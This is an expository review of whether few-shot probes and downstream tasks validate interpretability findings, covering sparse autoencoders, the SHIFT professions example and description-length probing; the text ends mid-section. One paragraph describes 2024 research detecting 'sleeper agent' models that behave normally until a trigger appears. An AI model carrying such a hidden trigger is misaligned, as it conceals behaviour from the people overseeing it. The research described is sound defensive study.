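# Few-shot downstream tasks as a test of whether interpretability findings are real

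## What a few-shot test is and what it is meant to show

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs by examining what happens inside them. A network's developers design how it learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up with and almost never know what those rules are. Much of the field's work is therefore a search for *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something with a name, such as a language, a mood or a type of object.

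An easy and common way to check a proposed feature is to use it in a *downstream task*, which is a task whose goal one can state without mentioning interpretability, such as sorting toxic messages from harmless ones. In a *few-shot test*, the researcher supplies only a handful of labelled examples and sees whether the features are good enough for a simple rule to perform the task.

Suppose a researcher has found a feature in a chatbot that seems to mean "harmful request". The chatbot's network processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called an *activation*. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the feature as a direction in that space. The researcher writes four harmful prompts and four harmless ones, and measures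 how far along that direction the activation of each prompt's last token lies. The researcher then sets a cut-off halfway between the two groups' averages. A rule like this, fitted to activations to predict a label, is called a *probe*. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on several hundred new prompts. These are *held-out* data, meaning the researcher did not use them to fit the rule or to choose the feature, the layer or any setting.

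If the rule sorts 95% of the new prompts correctly, the researcher might conclude that the network has a concept of a harmful request and that they have found it. A rule can't learn much from eight examples, so whatever made it work was presumably already in the network.

In one published test, *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) searched two of Alibaba's Qwen language models for features that fire more often on toxic texts than on clean ones, using 2,000 labelled texts of each kind per language. It then classified a new text as toxic if any of a few selected features fired anywhere in it. On 1,000 held-out English texts, this crude rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 at the best layer. (F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were toxic; 1 is perfect.) Across 13 languages, a tenth of the labels gave about 99% of the full performance. The team fitted no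 weights and used the labels only to choose features. This report therefore uses the word *readout* for everything the labels help to fix: the probe, the selected features, the layer and the settings.

### Where the features come from

Individual neurons, the single entries of an activation, are mostly poor candidates for features, even though they are the obvious ones to try. One neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A popular explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions, because each feature has its own direction and the directions can overlap a little. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very long list.

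A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train to recover the list and the sum. Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ entries. The SAE has a dictionary of $m$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_m$, with $m$ much larger than $d$, and it approximates $x$ in two steps:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j v_j .$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset, and applies a function $f$ that sets most of the results to zero. The numbers that survive are the strengths $z_j$. The second equation is the decoder, which adds up the dictionary directions in proportion to those strengths. A dictionary entry together with its strength is a *latent*, and a latent *fires* when its strength is above zero. In the standard version, training adjusts the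 weights, offsets and directions to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |z_j| \Big],$$

where the average runs over activations from a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large total strength, which pushes most latents to zero; $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Some newer designs drop the second term and simply cap the number of latents that may fire.

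This procedure uses no labels. A latent gets the name "harmful request" only afterwards, often from a person or another language model that has read the texts on which it fires most strongly.

The dictionaries are large. Those in *Qwen-Scope* have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 can fire per token, for activations of 2,048 to 5,120 entries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used public dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 model.

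Nobody can check such a dictionary against a right answer, because the network learned its features in training and no developer wrote them down. Human intuition is not a reliable guide to them either. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) with a Fourier transform, a method that researchers understood only in retrospect.

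The SAE doesn't settle the matter by itself either. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that retraining an SAE on the same data from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the latents. In a larger SAE, a latent for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and another for river banks. The survey recommends treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

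In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four current SAE designs on these activations, giving each exactly the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. SAEs might do better on real activations, but good reconstruction evidently does not guarantee the right features. This is a large part of why Kantamneni and colleagues also use downstream tasks as evidence.

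### Two simple readouts

The simplest readout needs no SAE. Let $T_1$ be the set of labelled harmful prompts and $T_0$ the set of harmless ones. The difference of class means is the direction

$$w = \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} x_i ,$$

and the score of a new prompt is $w^{\top}x$, its position along that direction. This has very little freedom to overfit, since the labels determine nothing except two averages.

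The method can work remarkably well, but its success is not always strong evidence of what the direction means. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues built $w$ from pairs such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. The resulting score separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. They explained that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. If they are right, the result shows that the difference was easy to detect, but it is much weaker evidence that this particular direction means "danger".

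The second readout does use the dictionary. With $z_{ij}$ for the strength of latent $j$ on prompt $i$, Kantamneni and colleagues compute for every latent the gap between its two class averages,

$$g_j = \left| \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{i \in T_1} z_{ij} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{i \in T_0} z_{ij} \right| ,$$

and keep the set $S$ of the $k$ latents with the largest gaps. They then fit a logistic regression to those latents alone:

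$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_{j \in S} \beta_j z_j\big)} ,$$

with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights $\beta_j$. They mostly take $k$ to be 16 or 128, and vary the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. Here the labels act twice, once in picking the latents and once in fitting the weights. With eight prompts and a dictionary of 131,000 latents, the picking is arguably the more worrying of the two.

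A probe's score is its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high AUC alone does not show that the SAE contributed anything. Showing that requires a *baseline*, a rival method that gets the same labels, such as logistic regression on the raw activations.

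### What "the model's own concept" can mean

Researchers who say that a network has a concept of harm may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the label is **decodable**, meaning that some readout can predict it from the activations of unseen inputs. Without a limit on the readout, this is close to trivial. A good enough classifier can detect a cat from a photograph's raw pixels, but we wouldn't say that the camera has the concept of a cat. Even a linear probe can predict a label by tracking something else that usually accompanies it. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on a robot-control model to predict how much of the current task remained. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 on ordinary runs. But when they changed the instruction, for example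 from moving a pear to moving an apple, and kept the camera images the same, the probe's output barely changed. The probe had apparently learned what a half-finished scene looks like, regardless of the instruction. They call this *weak decodability*, and reserve *strong decodability* for a probe that follows such changes without retraining.

A more demanding claim is that the representation makes the label **easy to learn**, meaning that a simple readout can learn it from few examples. A complex enough readout with enough examples can detect a cat from pixels, but a linear classifier trained on eight labelled photographs cannot. The same classifier applied to a late layer of a good vision network may well succeed. Ease of learning is what a few-shot test measures most directly. It is always relative to a baseline, such as the raw text, the raw activations, or a network with random weights.

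The strongest claim is that the network **uses** the distinction in computing its output. If it does, interfering with the feature should change the answer in the way we would expect from the feature's supposed meaning. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat going from "the information is present" to "the computation uses it" as a separate inference that needs its own evidence. Barez and colleagues go further and define a feature partly by its use, requiring that activity along it be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. Under that definition, a probe's score is not enough to establish a feature, because it measures only prediction.

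A small counting problem illustrates the gap between information that can be decoded from a network's activations and information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision network to count black shapes on a grid, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. The network divides each image into patches and computes an activation for each patch, plus one for a special summary token, which eventually carries the answer. In the final layers, the total count could be decoded with over 90% accuracy by a linear probe on a single patch containing a shape. They then ran the network on two images with different counts and replaced that patch's entire activation in one run with its counterpart from the other. This replaced everything any probe could have read from the patch, including the count, but in the final layers it did not change the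 network's answer.

The model might still use the count feature if other patches held the same information and made up for the swap. Huang and Chang offer a simpler explanation for the unchanged answer, which they call preliminary. They suggest that the answer is already fixed in the summary token by that depth, and no more information flows into it from the patches. Under either explanation, the high probe score did not predict the swap's lack of effect. Low scores could mislead too, since the swap did change the answer in the middle layers, where probes on the same kind of patch did poorly.

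A few-shot test on those final-layer patches might well have succeeded, and someone could have reported that the network's concept of number was there. When a readout with a few labels scores well on held-out inputs, does the score show that the label is decodable, that the representation makes it easy to learn, or that the network uses it? How strongly does the score count against rival explanations? The raw activations or a network with random weights might have done as well. The labels might have supplied the answer when the researcher used them to choose among thousands of latents and dozens of layers. They might also track something other than the concept they name. With so few examples, the researcher might simply have been lucky.

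## The view that solving a task validates the finding

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, makes the most explicit case that solving a task validates a finding in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability progress* (2025). Marks argues that if a finding lets researchers solve a problem nobody else can, this is evidence that the finding is real and significant, even if the problem is a toy one.

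Marks worries that an interpretability insight may be illusory, or that it may be true but unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) had already warned that methods built on intuition risk "illusory progress", and that some had caused it. Marks's favourite example is the saliency map, which is meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier but can look just as convincing for an untrained network. His example of a true insight with no obvious use is a hypothetical discovery that, because of a numerical quirk, the language model GPT-2 represents the phrase "tough luck" with a vector 1.00001 times larger than it should be.

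Researchers have controls for illusions, such as repeating an analysis on a network with random weights. But they mostly devised these controls after someone had made a new type of claim, so the newest claims tend to lack one. Marks proposes downstream tasks as a way around this delay, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, whatever type of claim it is. An insight that does solve a task is also more likely to matter in practice.

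The argument works only if the task is a downstream one and the method wins a *fair fight* against methods from outside interpretability that can use the same resources. Making a model more honest is a downstream task, but finding the circuit for a behaviour (the part of the network that produces it) is not, because only an interpretability method could do it. If a technique for making a model more honest uses some examples of honest answers, Marks would compare it with telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model on them. The technique has to beat the best existing baseline, which may be one the researcher has never thought of.

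Comparing methods on equal terms is harder than it sounds. *Pando*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, cites an earlier benchmark in which a competing method that used only the model's outputs had a large budget, while the SAE method supplied results for a fixed set of 50 prompts. *Pando* gives every method the same inputs.

Marks distinguishes three grades of demonstration. In a fair fight, the rivals keep to the rules of the task, however artificial. In a *no holds barred* demonstration, they may do anything, including collecting new data that would make the problem disappear. An *in the wild* demonstration tackles a problem that people actually face. Marks asks only for fair fights. The harder grades raise the question of which problems are likely to occur naturally. That question has little bearing on whether the finding is real, though Marks thinks arguments about the future can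 partly answer it.

Beating a good baseline at any task, even a toy one, is also some evidence that a field is close to being useful. Some neuroscientists have long hoped to develop a strong truth serum, but as far as Marks knows, nothing from neuroscience works better than alcohol. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a field needs a few more insights or many more.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants the field to analyse problems that matter, and not only toy problems that someone else might later turn to better use. That is probably good advice for making the field useful, but a toy task with strong competing methods seems a better test of whether a particular insight is real than a serious task with weak ones.

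### How far a success should move us

Marks makes the argument in words, but we can also write it as a rule for updating beliefs. Let $R$ be the claim that the finding is real and $S$ the observed success. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid S)}{P(\neg R \mid S)} \;=\; \frac{P(S \mid R)}{P(S \mid \neg R)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(\neg R)} .$$

The last fraction is the odds we gave the finding before the test, and the left side is the odds we should give it afterwards. The fraction between them is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely success is if the finding is real than if it is not. Marks's claim that illusory insights fail in use means that $P(S \mid \neg R)$ is small.

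We can return to the chatbot example with invented numbers. A researcher proposes that a few latents are the chatbot's concept of a harmful request, and we give this a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. A probe on those latents sorts 90% of new prompts correctly, while the only baseline, calling every prompt harmless, is right 60% of the time. We might guess that real latents had an 80% chance of doing this well and spurious ones had an 8% chance. The result is then 10 times as likely if the latents are real, so the odds become 10 to 4 and our confidence rises to about 71%.

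Now suppose someone uses the same labelled prompts to draw up a list of suspicious words, such as "poison" and "explosive", and scores 89% with it. The probe's score hasn't changed, but we have learned that the task is easy for anything that reacts to certain words. A latent that fires on "poison" even in a question about keeping rat poison away from children would probably have done just as well. If we raise the 8% to 72% to reflect this, the ratio drops to 1.1 and our confidence to about 22%, which is almost where we started.

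It would be different if the probe had clearly beaten the word list. Suppose real latents had a 40% chance of doing so and spurious ones 5%. A win would then have a likelihood ratio of 8. A loss would have a ratio of 0.63 (60% over 95%), which would lower the probability that the latent is real only from 20% to 14%. On these numbers, a win is much stronger evidence for the finding than a loss is against it. Real concepts can easily lose to a good baseline simply because the task is easy.

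### The professor and the nurse

Marks's own main example turned out to have a strong baseline that nobody had tried. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) set out to build a classifier that tells professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Labelled biographies are plentiful, so this is not a few-shot test in the usual sense, but labels that separate profession from gender are scarce.

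They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, averaged over the tokens of each biography. Then they tested it on biographies of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to classify gender.

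Their remedy, called SHIFT, starts by working out which latents the classifier depends on. For each latent $a$ and biography $x$, they estimate

$$\mathrm{IE}(a; x) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x),$$

where $m(x)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A large positive value means that the classifier does worse when the latent is switched off. Switching off every latent in turn would take too long, so they approximate the effects with gradients. This left 67 latents.

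A person then inspects each latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words whose probability changes most when it is removed. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same one-sided biographies.

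SHIFT raised profession accuracy to 88.5%, and to 93.1% with the extra training, which matches a classifier trained on balanced data. Gender accuracy fell almost to chance. The main baseline was a *concept bottleneck*, a classifier that uses only how closely an activation matches each of a list of concepts, and it reached 83.3%. Marks could think of no other reasonable baseline, because the standard ways of removing an unwanted cue need data in which the cue does not always predict the label. Marks and colleagues also tried switching off 55 neurons instead of latents. Profession accuracy was only 75.5%, even though they chose the neurons using gender labels from the balanced set, an advantage SHIFT did not have.

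About nine months later, Tim Hua found a much simpler competing method, which was to delete the pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and train an ordinary linear classifier on the rest (*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, 2025).

| Method | Profession accuracy, balanced set | Accuracy for the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
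| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with extra training | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |
| Gendered words deleted, layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

The two results are not fully comparable. SHIFT's classifier reads layer 4, where word deletion did slightly worse than SHIFT. Hua's best figure comes from layer 1. If Hua chose that layer for its score on the balanced set, the baseline benefited from labels that SHIFT never used. Word deletion also requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT can expose a cue that nobody had noticed.

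Another of Hua's experiments gives more direct evidence about what the latents represent. Ten of the 55 sit immediately after the embedding layer, where the network has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet used any context. A latent there can react to the word "she", but not to a passage that reveals a woman's gender in some other way. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy, and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% for switching off only the other 45. So most of SHIFT's improvement can be achieved by switching off latents that recognise only individual words.

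Marks accepted the criticism. In a comment on Hua's post, Marks wrote that the experiment showed that SHIFT works as intended, but not that it beats other methods. The first result was not guaranteed, since enough information about gender might have survived for the classifier to learn it again. Marks also pointed out that SHIFT might fail on the same harder tasks where one would expect word deletion to fail. Marks took the 84% from the later latents, together with similar results elsewhere, as only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. In the 2025 essay, Marks writes that SHIFT may be just "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it succeeds and token deletion fails.

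How strongly a solved task supports a finding depends on the rival explanation. SHIFT's success is strong evidence against the latents being noise, since switching off the same number of neurons helped much less. But it does little to show whether the latents represent the concept of gender or words like "she", because either kind would have produced the same success. A researcher who says that a task has validated a feature should say which alternative the task has made less likely.

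The professions task is still in use. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used it in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* to compare a new method of finding the relevant latents with an existing one. The new method reached comparable accuracy with much less compute, which is a good reason to prefer it. Given Hua's result, though, high accuracy on this task is poor evidence that either method has found concepts richer than words.

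### Judging interpretability by what it enables

Marks recommends that more, though not all, interpretability researchers use downstream tasks. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) want to make something similar a core criterion for judging the field. They call work *actionable* if its insights lead people to make decisions that serve goals outside interpretability and that they would not have made otherwise. They rate it on how precisely it specifies the action and how much evidence there is that the action helps. They care mainly about practical impact, but they also share Marks's reason, which is that using a finding provides evidence that it reflects the model and is not an artefact of the analysis.

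Orgad and colleagues object to "grading on a curve", meaning comparing interpretability methods only with each other. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods. Besides beating such baselines, they want a finding to carry over to other models and settings, and they want intervening on a component to change the target behaviour while leaving unrelated behaviour alone. Testing for generalisation might have caught the problem with SHIFT early, since a latent for "she" should help little with biographies that reveal gender in other ways.

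Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives nearly the same two reasons as Marks in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He says objective tasks help researchers find true insights, because it is very easy to fool oneself, and well-chosen tasks help them find useful ones. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues allow for curiosity-driven research, but they advise researchers to limit the time they spend exploring and to find a task that can validate the result. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, complains that such proposals overlook decision theory, which already has precise tools for the problem.

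A commenter on Marks's post thought it gave too much weight to tasks. The post ends with imaginary conversations in which Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has to justify his theory to the head of AT&T. Marks favours the answer that points to a problem nobody else can solve. The commenter preferred the answer that appeals to the theory's inherent interest, because information theory has proved useful far outside its original domain and its elegance was the best predictor of that. The reply in the thread was that a single successful application is better evidence of broad usefulness than elegance is, since many elegant mathematical structures have no use, but that after enough applications, one more would be weaker evidence than elegance.

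The commenter has some historical support. Potts lists number theory and information theory among fields that people once considered irrelevant, so a lack of early applications is not a good reason to dismiss a field. But this list includes only fields that eventually succeeded, and we don't know how many equally elegant ones never did.

The dispute is mostly about whether insights are important. Elegance is less helpful for telling whether they are illusory, since a tidy account of a network can appeal to us just because it is tidy, which is close to what Leavitt and Morcos warned about. Generality seems more promising. If a finding correctly predicts what happens in networks and data that weren't used to produce it, that is evidence that it is real, even if nobody has found a use for it yet.

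## The view that learning from few labels reveals what is already there

Marks's argument works with any number of labels, as long as rival methods get the same ones. On another view, learning a readout from only a few labels is itself evidence that most of what it needed was already in the representation.

### What a handful of labels leaves open

Suppose the researcher in the chatbot example has eight labelled prompts and a thousand unlabelled ones. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to sort the thousand into harmful and harmless, and the eight labels rule out none of them. Something besides the labels must explain why the probe sorts nearly all the prompts correctly.

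Allowing only linear rules doesn't narrow the choice much. If an activation has 4,000 entries, the weight vectors that give eight prompts exactly the scores we want will normally fill a space of 3,992 dimensions, and they can disagree about almost any new prompt. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, likewise point out that many choices of weights in a large network fit the training data perfectly, but only some of them work on new data. A learner therefore needs a built-in way to choose among rules that fit equally well, such as favouring small weights. The difference of class means is an extreme case, since it allows only one direction for any given set of labelled examples.

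If the researcher fixes the prompts and the readout in advance, there are only $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign binary labels to eight prompts, so training the readout can produce at most 256 different rules. Whatever narrowed all the possible rules down to those 256 was in place before the first label. It might have been the activations or the readout's built-in bias toward some rules, though a clever choice of prompts could also have contributed.

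Learning theorists often express a preference among rules as a *description length*. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives each rule a length in bits, with at most $2^k$ rules of length $k$ or less, and considers a learner that always takes the shortest rule consistent with the data. If the right rule has length $k$, about $k/\epsilon$ examples are enough to bring the error down to $\epsilon$. Short rules therefore need few examples, but a rule's length depends on the language it is written in. Naming one latent in a dictionary of 131,000 takes about 17 bits, while a rule for harmfulness written in terms of individual letters would be far longer. Eight yes-or-no labels carry at most 8 bits, so they can pick out the right latent only if the activations already rule out most of the others.

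Good performance from few labels could still come from either the representation or the readout. Researchers usually test this by training the same simple readout on a trained network's activations, an untrained network's activations, and the raw input. If it does well only on the first, the readout's inductive biases can't fully explain the result.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned ease of learning into a measurable quantity. They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and the two have agreed on a type of probe and a way to train it. Alice sends the first block of labels without using a probe, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label if there are $K$ classes. Both then train the same probe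 on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the third block, and so on.

A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. If the blocks end after $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$ labels, and $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ of them, the length of this *online code* is

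$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \; \sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j \mid x_j).$$

As an illustration, take 64 yes-or-no labels and two imaginary representations, A and B.

| Labels in the block | Labels the probe has already seen | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
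| **Total for 64 labels** | | **25.6 bits** | **34.8 bits** |

The final probes on A and B are equally good. At 0.2 bits per label, each typically gives the right label a probability of about 87%. After only eight labels, the probe on A gave the right label a probability of about 66%, and the probe on B about 52%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Testing only the final probes would show no difference between A and B. The online code is shorter for A because the number of bits needed per label fell earlier.

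Part of each total comes from uncertainty that remains even with the final probe. At 0.2 bits per label, that part is 12.8 bits for 64 labels. Voita and Titov interpret the rest, 12.8 bits for A and 22 for B, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between a curve and its final level, where the curve plots bits per label against the number of labels seen.

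Voita and Titov tried the method on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predict a word's part of speech. In one comparison, they randomized all the weights above ELMo's word embeddings. The best layer's accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code grew from 192,000 bits to 294,000. Code length also distinguished the real task from control tasks, in which each word gets an arbitrary label, even in a case where accuracy was higher on the arbitrary labels.

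Codelength separates a trained network from a random one more clearly than accuracy does, but it still needs a baseline. A probe on the word embeddings alone took 462,000 bits. A probe on the trained layer took 270,000 fewer, but random weights achieved 168,000 of that reduction simply by giving the probe access to a word's context. If Voita and Titov had compared ELMo only with its own embeddings, they would have greatly overestimated the effect of its training.

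Researchers still use the method on language models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to properties of speech sounds, because ordinary probes can do well even on random labels or untrained representations.

### Why the ranking can flip

Like accuracy, the online code has the weakness that its ranking of two representations can depend on how many labels we have. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, illustrate this with an artificial task. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label says whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. One representation is the label itself, flipped at random in, say, 10% of cases. The other is the original string. With few labels,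 the noisy label is the better representation, because a probe that simply copies it is right 90% of the time. But once the labelled strings include $d$ that are linearly independent, a probe that can solve the resulting equations will find the secret positions from the original strings and predict every label correctly.

The same thing happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the activations of a network trained on photographs, and the code of an autoencoder trained on the digits without labels. With 60 labelled digits, the autoencoder was best, with a loss of 0.70 against 0.88 for the photograph network and 1.54 for the pixels. With about 32,000, it was worst, with a loss of 0.13 against 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for the pixels. When they probed ELMo for parts of speech, the word-embedding layer had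 the shortest code on a dataset of 461 examples and by far the longest on one of 475,000. A test with few labels can evidently favour word-level information over something richer. This is relevant to SHIFT because much of its success came from latents for single words.

Their remedy is to fix in advance what counts as solving the task. Let $L(i)$ be the expected loss on new inputs of a probe trained on $i$ labels, and let $\varepsilon$ be the loss that we would accept. The *surplus description length* is

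$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

This measure adds up the probe's excess loss until the loss falls to $\varepsilon$ and ignores everything after that. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 bits, and assuming the probes get no worse, the total is roughly 12.8 bits for A and 22 for B. Another thousand labels would lengthen both online codes but leave these two totals unchanged. A simpler measure, the *sample complexity*, is the number of labels needed to reach $\varepsilon$. At a target loss of 0.1, the photograph network needed 3,395 labelled digits and the pixels needed all 31,936, while the autoencoder never reached that loss.

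With 60 digits, none of the three came close to the target, so Whitney and colleagues could report only lower bounds. A few-shot test may well have too few labels to reach the target too. It shows which representation predicts better from a few labels, and this may not be the one with more information about the label. An SAE that discards part of the activation but puts a concept into a single latent might beat the raw activations with eight labels and lose to them with a thousand.

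### The geometry of class averages

These measures tell us how easy a representation is to learn from, but not what makes it easy. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked this out for the simplest readout, which takes the difference of class means and puts the cut-off halfway between them. They picture the activations of all images of a concept as a cloud of points. If the readout gets $m$ examples each of concepts $a$ and $b$, the probability that it misclassifies a new example of $a$ is

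$$\text{error}_a = H(\text{SNR}_a), \qquad H(z) = \int_z^\infty \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dt,$$

where the main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio are

$$\text{SNR}_a \approx \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2 + \big(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1\big)/m}{\sqrt{\,1/(D_a m) + \lVert \Delta \cdot U_b \rVert^2/m + \lVert \Delta \cdot U_a \rVert^2\,}} .$$

$H$ is the area in the tail of a bell curve, so a ratio of 0 gives an error of 50% and a ratio of 2 gives about 2%. $\Delta$ is the vector from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other, measured in units of $R_a$, the spread of cloud $a$. The error falls as the clouds get further apart.

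The second term in the numerator is a bias against the more spread-out concept. The average of a few examples differs from the true centre of the concept's cloud of examples, and the error is larger when the cloud is wide. New examples from the wide cloud therefore tend to be further from the estimated centre than from the true one, so more of them are misclassified.

In the denominator, $D_a$ is the effective number of directions in which examples of $a$ vary. When there are many such directions, chance differences between examples tend to average out, which reduces the noise. $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold the directions in which each cloud spreads, so the last two terms are large when examples of the same concept vary along the line between the two centres. The terms divided by $m$ shrink as the number of examples grows, but the final term does not, so this readout can keep making mistakes with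 unlimited examples, even where another linear readout would make none.

The following example applies the formula to invented numbers, with a squared distance of 0.4, equal spreads, and 0.01 for each of the two overlap terms.

| Effective dimensions of the cloud | Error with 1 example per concept | Error with 10 | Error with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28% | 8% | 2% |
| 40 | 17% | 4% | 2% |

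The centres are equally far apart in both rows. The concept in the second row is easier to learn from one example only because its examples vary in more ways, and the advantage eventually disappears. So different few-shot scores for two concepts don't necessarily mean that the network separates one better than the other.

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory on ResNet50, a vision network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They took 1,000 new kinds, such as the coati and the numbat (two small mammals), and had the readout tell them apart in pairs. Its average accuracy was 92.0% from one example of each and 98.6% from five. With five examples, the same readout's accuracy was only 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the activations of an untrained ResNet50. The formula also predicted well which pairs would be hard. These results are very strong evidence that the accuracy came from the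 trained network's representation, since the readout was the same throughout and did far worse without it.

Equal accuracy can still have different causes. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that few-shot accuracy varies across the human visual cortex mainly because of the distance between the clouds, but across most layers of deep networks because of the number of dimensions. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies the theory to the layers of LLaMA-3-8B, so we can break down a language model's few-shot score in the same way.

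### Skills that a language model already has

Recent work on language models uses description length to ask whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or brings out something it could already do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, train the model on $n$ examples and define

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{i-1}(y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}} ,$$

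where $\ell_{i-1}(y_i)$ is the cost of the $i$-th label just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average cost on new examples. This is close to what Voita and Titov call the cost of the probe, with a whole language model in the probe's place. For random labels it is about zero, because the finished model predicts new ones no better than before.

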